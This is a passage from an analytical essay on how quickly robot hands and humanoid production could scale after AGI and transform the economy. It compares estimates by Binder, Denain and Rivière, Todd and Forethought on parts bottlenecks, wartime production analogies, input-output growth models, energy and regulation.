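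An hour of successful teleoperation also doesn't prove that the hand will last a month or work at a useful speed. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine that robots are heavy and stiff, so without good force control they have to handle things slowly to avoid damage. Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid moves "like molasses" when it grasps car parts. Robots can offset slowness by working longer hours, since a robot working 168 hours a week at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person working 42. But slowness does rule out jobs in which an object must be handled quickly.

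Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies the test to examples going back several decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Binder argues that robot hands are already better than these hooks, so a sufficiently intelligent controller could do a great deal with them.

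The prosthesis comparison is slightly generous to robots, because the cable lets the wearer feel how hard it is pulling and many wearers have a healthy second hand. The remote manipulators are better evidence because the operator does the whole job through the machine. But companies used them only where people could not go, which shows that the work was possible, not that it was cheap. Binder replies that the high cost came from needing a human operator, and that AI would remove that need.

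### How fast could AI improve the hardware?

If better hands are necessary, automated researchers would have to design them, and someone would have to build them and test them until they break. Inference Magazine illustrates this work with projects funded by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One group is making an electronic skin that combines strain and temperature sensors with a material whose conductivity changes under pressure. Another is developing an artificial muscle that contracts when current runs through it but still needs a very high voltage. A third wants to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets.

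AI could propose materials for robot skin, predict their behaviour and choose where to put the sensors. But the models behind those predictions need measurements from real samples, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing a skin through a month of hard use. Researchers also have to find out whether a factory can make the skin.

Testing a robot hand for a million grasps takes 35 days at one grasp every three seconds. AI researchers could test hundreds of designs side by side, but each new generation would depend on the last one's results, so ten generations would take about a year, plus the time to make the prototypes. Heavier loads would speed up the tests but might miss failures that come only with age. This delay fits within Aschenbrenner's "few years" if hands need only better versions of existing parts. It could be much longer if they need an unfamiliar material that nobody yet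 knows how to manufacture. Quanta Magazine's interviewees wanted better touch sensors and hands, but none thought that breakthroughs such as artificial muscles were necessary.

### Every manual task, or enough to build machines

Brooks is arguing against the promise that humanoids will be able to do any manual job without changes to the job. He told one reader that people without arms can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them", and that humanoid makers claim no restructuring will be needed. Binder expects a lot of restructuring. Today's factories require dexterity because engineers designed them around workers with hands, but a robot arm with a drill bolted to it doesn't need fingers to hold the drill and squeeze the trigger.

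Complex hands seem to work better in existing factories. In a Xiaomi study of 1,827 factory procedures, cited by Pei, hands with 17 to 21 independent movements had 15–38% higher stable-grasp success than hands with 6 to 15. Xiaomi makes a 21-movement hand, so it has an interest in that result. Boston Dynamics instead gave Atlas a gripper with seven movements, because a hand has to lift heavy objects and survive hitting a table or falling.

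Brooks's warning about walking robots also matters more in homes and elderly care than in factories. Full-size humanoids balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and when one falls, those legs can seriously injure a bystander. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and, by Brooks's estimate, needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking. Following that advice would keep such robots out of elderly care and most homes, but a factory can put them behind a fence or give them wheels.

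Repair will be harder than assembly to redesign for robots. An engineer can choose parts that suit a simple gripper, but a repairer has to deal with whatever broke, which may mean freeing a seized bolt or feeling for a connector out of sight. Robots whose hands wear out every month or two would create a lot of this work. Pei recommends hands with modules that can be swapped quickly, which would simplify some repairs. People could do the rest at first. Imperfect hands therefore need not delay the start of a robot-building boom, but they could keep it dependent on human labour.

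## How fast robots could be built and change the economy

Even if automated researchers succeed in making robots that can do most manual work, factories still have to build them, and so far they build very few. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

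### Robot production in 2026

Output has roughly tripled since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at about 16,000. Other counts for the first half are higher. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at over 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts presumably don't all use the same definition of "humanoid".

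According to Counterpoint's figures, humanoid production is doubling about every seven months. Denain and Rivière found a doubling time of six months for 2022–2025 but didn't trust it, because the numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. Most humanoids still go to similar uses. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The growth shows that manufacturers can expand quickly, but it is weak evidence about demand for robot labour.

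Humanoids are also only part of the supply of robots. The world makes about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and an AI that could control a humanoid could presumably control an arm bolted to a workbench.

### Factories, gearboxes and wartime production

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They first look at wars, when governments needed complex goods in a hurry:

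| Case | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold |

In the most comparable wartime cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will have reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and will be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A wartime boost would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring production to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their starting point looks reasonable so far, since production would need to double only every ten months from its third-quarter 2026 rate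 to reach it.

They then lower the estimate because it takes time to build factories and make parts. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a car plant, however, can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six, so current supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, because the parts need precision to micrometres but no clean rooms. Dexterous hands would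 worsen the shortage, since the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if most makers copied Tesla's current hands, which have roughly 50 actuators each. Simple grippers would make it easier to build robots quickly, and they are also more durable.

Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. For comparison, IDC (2026) forecast in April that ordinary growth would bring shipments to just over 510,000 in 2030.

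The estimate leaves out two things that matter a great deal to Aschenbrenner's argument: robots building robots, and superintelligent AI managing the expansion. Using robots to build robots may change little in the early years. By Denain and Rivière's figures, plants making 10 million humanoids a year would employ only 40,000 to 120,000 people, so a shortage of assembly workers would be unlikely to limit production. Robot labour would help more with construction and with making parts and machine tools, but only once there were enough robots. Superintelligent management could help from the start, by finding design faults sooner and getting production lines to work properly.

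### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reached a much higher figure in 2025. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the weight of the world's cars:

1. Car makers build about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of complex machinery.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg.
3. If converted plants could turn out half as much weight in robots as they did in cars, they would make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

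Todd expects prices to fall fast enough to create the demand. He assumes that costs drop 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings would then cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000, since $0.8^{10}$ is roughly 0.11. Over three years of continuous work, that price comes to about 40 cents an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing. This assumes the robot lasts that long, whereas wear on a Wuji Hand alone would cost about $22 an hour.

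The main difference between the two estimates is that Todd calculates the limit on production by weight, while Denain and Rivière calculate it from floor space and parts. They estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars that a car factory makes. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times the current supply, and the presses that stamp car doors cannot cut the precision gears these require.

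Their floor-space figure is based on one small factory's stated target, and Tesla's plans imply something closer to Todd's ratio. Tesla is replacing its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont, California, which it had rated at about 100,000 cars a year, with a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that most of the line was in place by October and that Elon Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate. Musk had announced the conversion early in 2026, so reaching that rate will take nearly two years from the announcement even if all goes well.

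Installing the machinery was quicker than settling the design. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla is still changing the robot, especially its hand, and doubts the reliability of its custom gears. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, adds that Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it has made. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the one in shortest supply limits how fast Tesla can build it. This favours Denain and Rivière's method of looking for the scarcest part, although a superintelligence might settle the design much sooner.

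The time allowed also differs, but this explains little of the gap. Production would have to grow tenfold each year to go from 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 to a billion a year two years later. American synthetic rubber production, the fastest-growing wartime case in Denain and Rivière's study, grew 4.65-fold a year. Todd says that the expansion would probably take much longer without car factories, and that production starting at 10,000 robots a year and doubling annually would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in past industries.

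### What AI could do with human workers

The economy might grow a great deal before robots are common. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace them, including in the factories that make robots. In the third, very small machines build things far faster than ordinary factories can.

Forethought suggests that the first stage, which Aschenbrenner also expects, could raise output about tenfold. AI could watch people at work through wearable cameras and give them instant advice, which might double the average worker's output. Better-run organisations might triple output, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. People who lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

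A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate for physical output in the short run. The best firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't replace. Under the textbook production function, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by only about 60%. Better instructions also don't increase the amount of steel a furnace can hold. Still, even a twofold gain would be enormous, and it would require no new robots.

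### How robots would make growth faster

The important number in Forethought's second stage is how long robots and other machines take to produce their own equivalent. One of Forethought's two estimates is based on American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own equipment and buildings each year. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut to one.

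The other method is to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. A robot that works day and night at twice an average labourer's pace might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would earn back its price in five months. After adding the cost of new factories, Forethought again estimates about a year. Its appendix more cautiously concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that robots' earnings need not fund the expansion, because such high returns would attract outside investors. Money would then matter less than how quickly factories could be built.

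Binder uses a more detailed method. Government statisticians record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings it used. An aircraft maker needs aluminium, and the smelter needs electricity, which in turn requires power stations. Binder treats robots and computer chips as further products that the economy can make, and looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Leaving out wear and tear, the condition is

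$$x = Ax + g\,Bx$$

where $x$ is the output of each industry, $A$ the materials and services used up per unit of output, $B$ the machines and buildings needed per unit of yearly output, and $g$ the growth rate. Whatever production does not use up becomes new machines and buildings.

Suppose, for example, that an economy makes only one product. Half of all output goes back into production as materials, and making a dollar's worth of goods a year takes 70 cents' worth of machinery. Then $g = 0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, and the economy doubles in roughly a year.

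Across the full 402 industries, Binder again finds that output doubles about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

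This is a maximum for an economy that reinvests all its output. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half would double every 20 months. But the 2017 figures include costs that exist only because people work in the factories, and an economy without those costs could grow faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems as examples.

### How long the first doubling takes

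Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist, objects in Nautilus that Aschenbrenner's argument is circular. Robots are supposed to build the factories, but the factories need materials that other robots would have to mine and transport, and those robots need factories too. The first factories must come from today's economy, with its slow planning approvals and human workers. She also argues that greatly increasing production of one advanced product requires increasing production of everything that goes into it, and concludes that a robot revolution will take "decades at best".

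The second point is a good objection to Todd's estimate but not to Binder's, since input-output tables exist to count everything that goes into a product. Her first point is also correct, and it is possible to work out roughly how much delay it causes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which sets out the transition, investors divert a share $s$ of today's output $Y$ each year to build a fully automated sector with capital $K$. That sector reinvests everything and grows at rate $g$:

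$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY, \qquad K(t) = \frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)$$

If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output has doubled when the automated sector's output, $gK$, equals the whole economy's initial output, $Y$. With yearly doubling, that takes 6.7 years if investors divert 1% of output, 4.4 years at 5%, and 2.6 years at 20%. Raising investment from 1% to 20% therefore shortens the time by only about four years.

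In Binder's fuller model, total output also takes several years to double for the first time. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors compete for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive and factories may even hire more people.

Hossenfelder is therefore right that the existing economy would slow the start, but she gives no calculation showing that the delay would last decades rather than years. She cites CERN, which spent years and $20 million just planning its next particle collider. That example shows how slowly institutions approve large projects, but a unique scientific instrument tells us little about mass production. Binder's figures could still be too fast, because an average for a whole industry can hide a shortage of one kind of gearbox.

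### From 10 million robots to a billion

Suppose there are 10 million capable robots at the end of 2030. This is optimistic even by Denain and Rivière's plausible range, since a production rate of 10 million a year reached only that December would leave fewer than 10 million in existence. Getting to a billion means multiplying the number by 100, which takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, doublings:

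| Doubling time | Years to a billion robots | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.3 | 2034 |
| One year | 6.6 | 2037 |
| Two years | 13.3 | 2044 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 4.7 | 2035 |

The last row uses Forethought's idea that robots become cheaper as factories make more of them, so their number grows faster. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

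In this example, the number of robots starts growing fast years before the effects are large. Ten million robots working around the clock would do the work of about 40 million people, while billions of people do physical work today. The robot workforce could double in 2031 and still add only 1 or 2% to the world's physical labour. By the end of 2033, 80 million robots would do the work of 320 million people, which is a large industry but still a minor part of the labour supply. In 2037 a billion robots would do the work of 4 billion people, probably more than all the physical work people do now.

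Robots could stop being a rare and experimental product by about 2030 but still take most of the following decade to transform the world economy. Individual industries or countries could change much sooner if they bought most of the early robots. These dates depend on capable robots being ready at the end of 2027, and each year of delay would push them back by about a year.

### Jobs that only people can do

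Binder's yearly doubling assumes that machines can do every job in the automated sector. Jones and Tonetti built an economic model in which every task is essential, so total production stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited. They call the tasks that limit production "weak links".

Binder replies that people freed from other work could do whatever machines cannot. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned to do the rest. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti, because production still has a ceiling, though it is more than four doublings away. If machines could not do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

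The reply also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. If those jobs involve repairing high-voltage equipment or aligning precision machine tools, people will need training, and they may live too far from the work. AI advice through a headset would help with training, but workers might still have to move. A shortage of skilled repairers could therefore slow growth long before the 20-fold limit.

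### Energy and raw materials

Robots themselves need little electricity. Todd uses a figure of 0.3 kilowatts for Tesla's humanoid. At that rate, 10 million robots would need 3 gigawatts, the output of about three typical power stations. A billion robots working continuously would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the world's current electricity generation.

The mines, smelters and factories where the robots worked would need far more electricity. Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double, because power stations require so much capital, and another two years to double again. This is one reason the economy grows slowly at first. At today's costs, an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. In the example above, that would delay reaching a billion robots from 2037 to 2044.

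Binder thinks minerals other than oil are less of a problem because mining is only about 1% of output. If mining costs rose tenfold, they would still be only about 9% of the new total. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objects that replacing today's gold and silver production with metal from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would switch to substitutes long before paying that much, as the commenter partly accepts, but redesigning electronics around different metals could take time.

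### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could ban robots from some jobs or delay the factories and power lines needed to expand production. Binder answers that the profits would be so large that at least some governments would allow the robots. If one American state kept them out, factories would move to another, and if the United States kept them out and China did not, China would gain a far larger industrial base.

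That is a good reason to think robot production would eventually expand somewhere, but a much weaker reason to think it would expand quickly. A country that welcomes robots may lack the suppliers and power stations to make them, and a country that has these may take years to approve new sites. China looks best placed for now because it builds quickly and already makes most of the world's humanoids.

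Binder also says that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But a few extra years make a big difference to Aschenbrenner's claim that robots would delay AI's effects by only a few years after AGI arrives.
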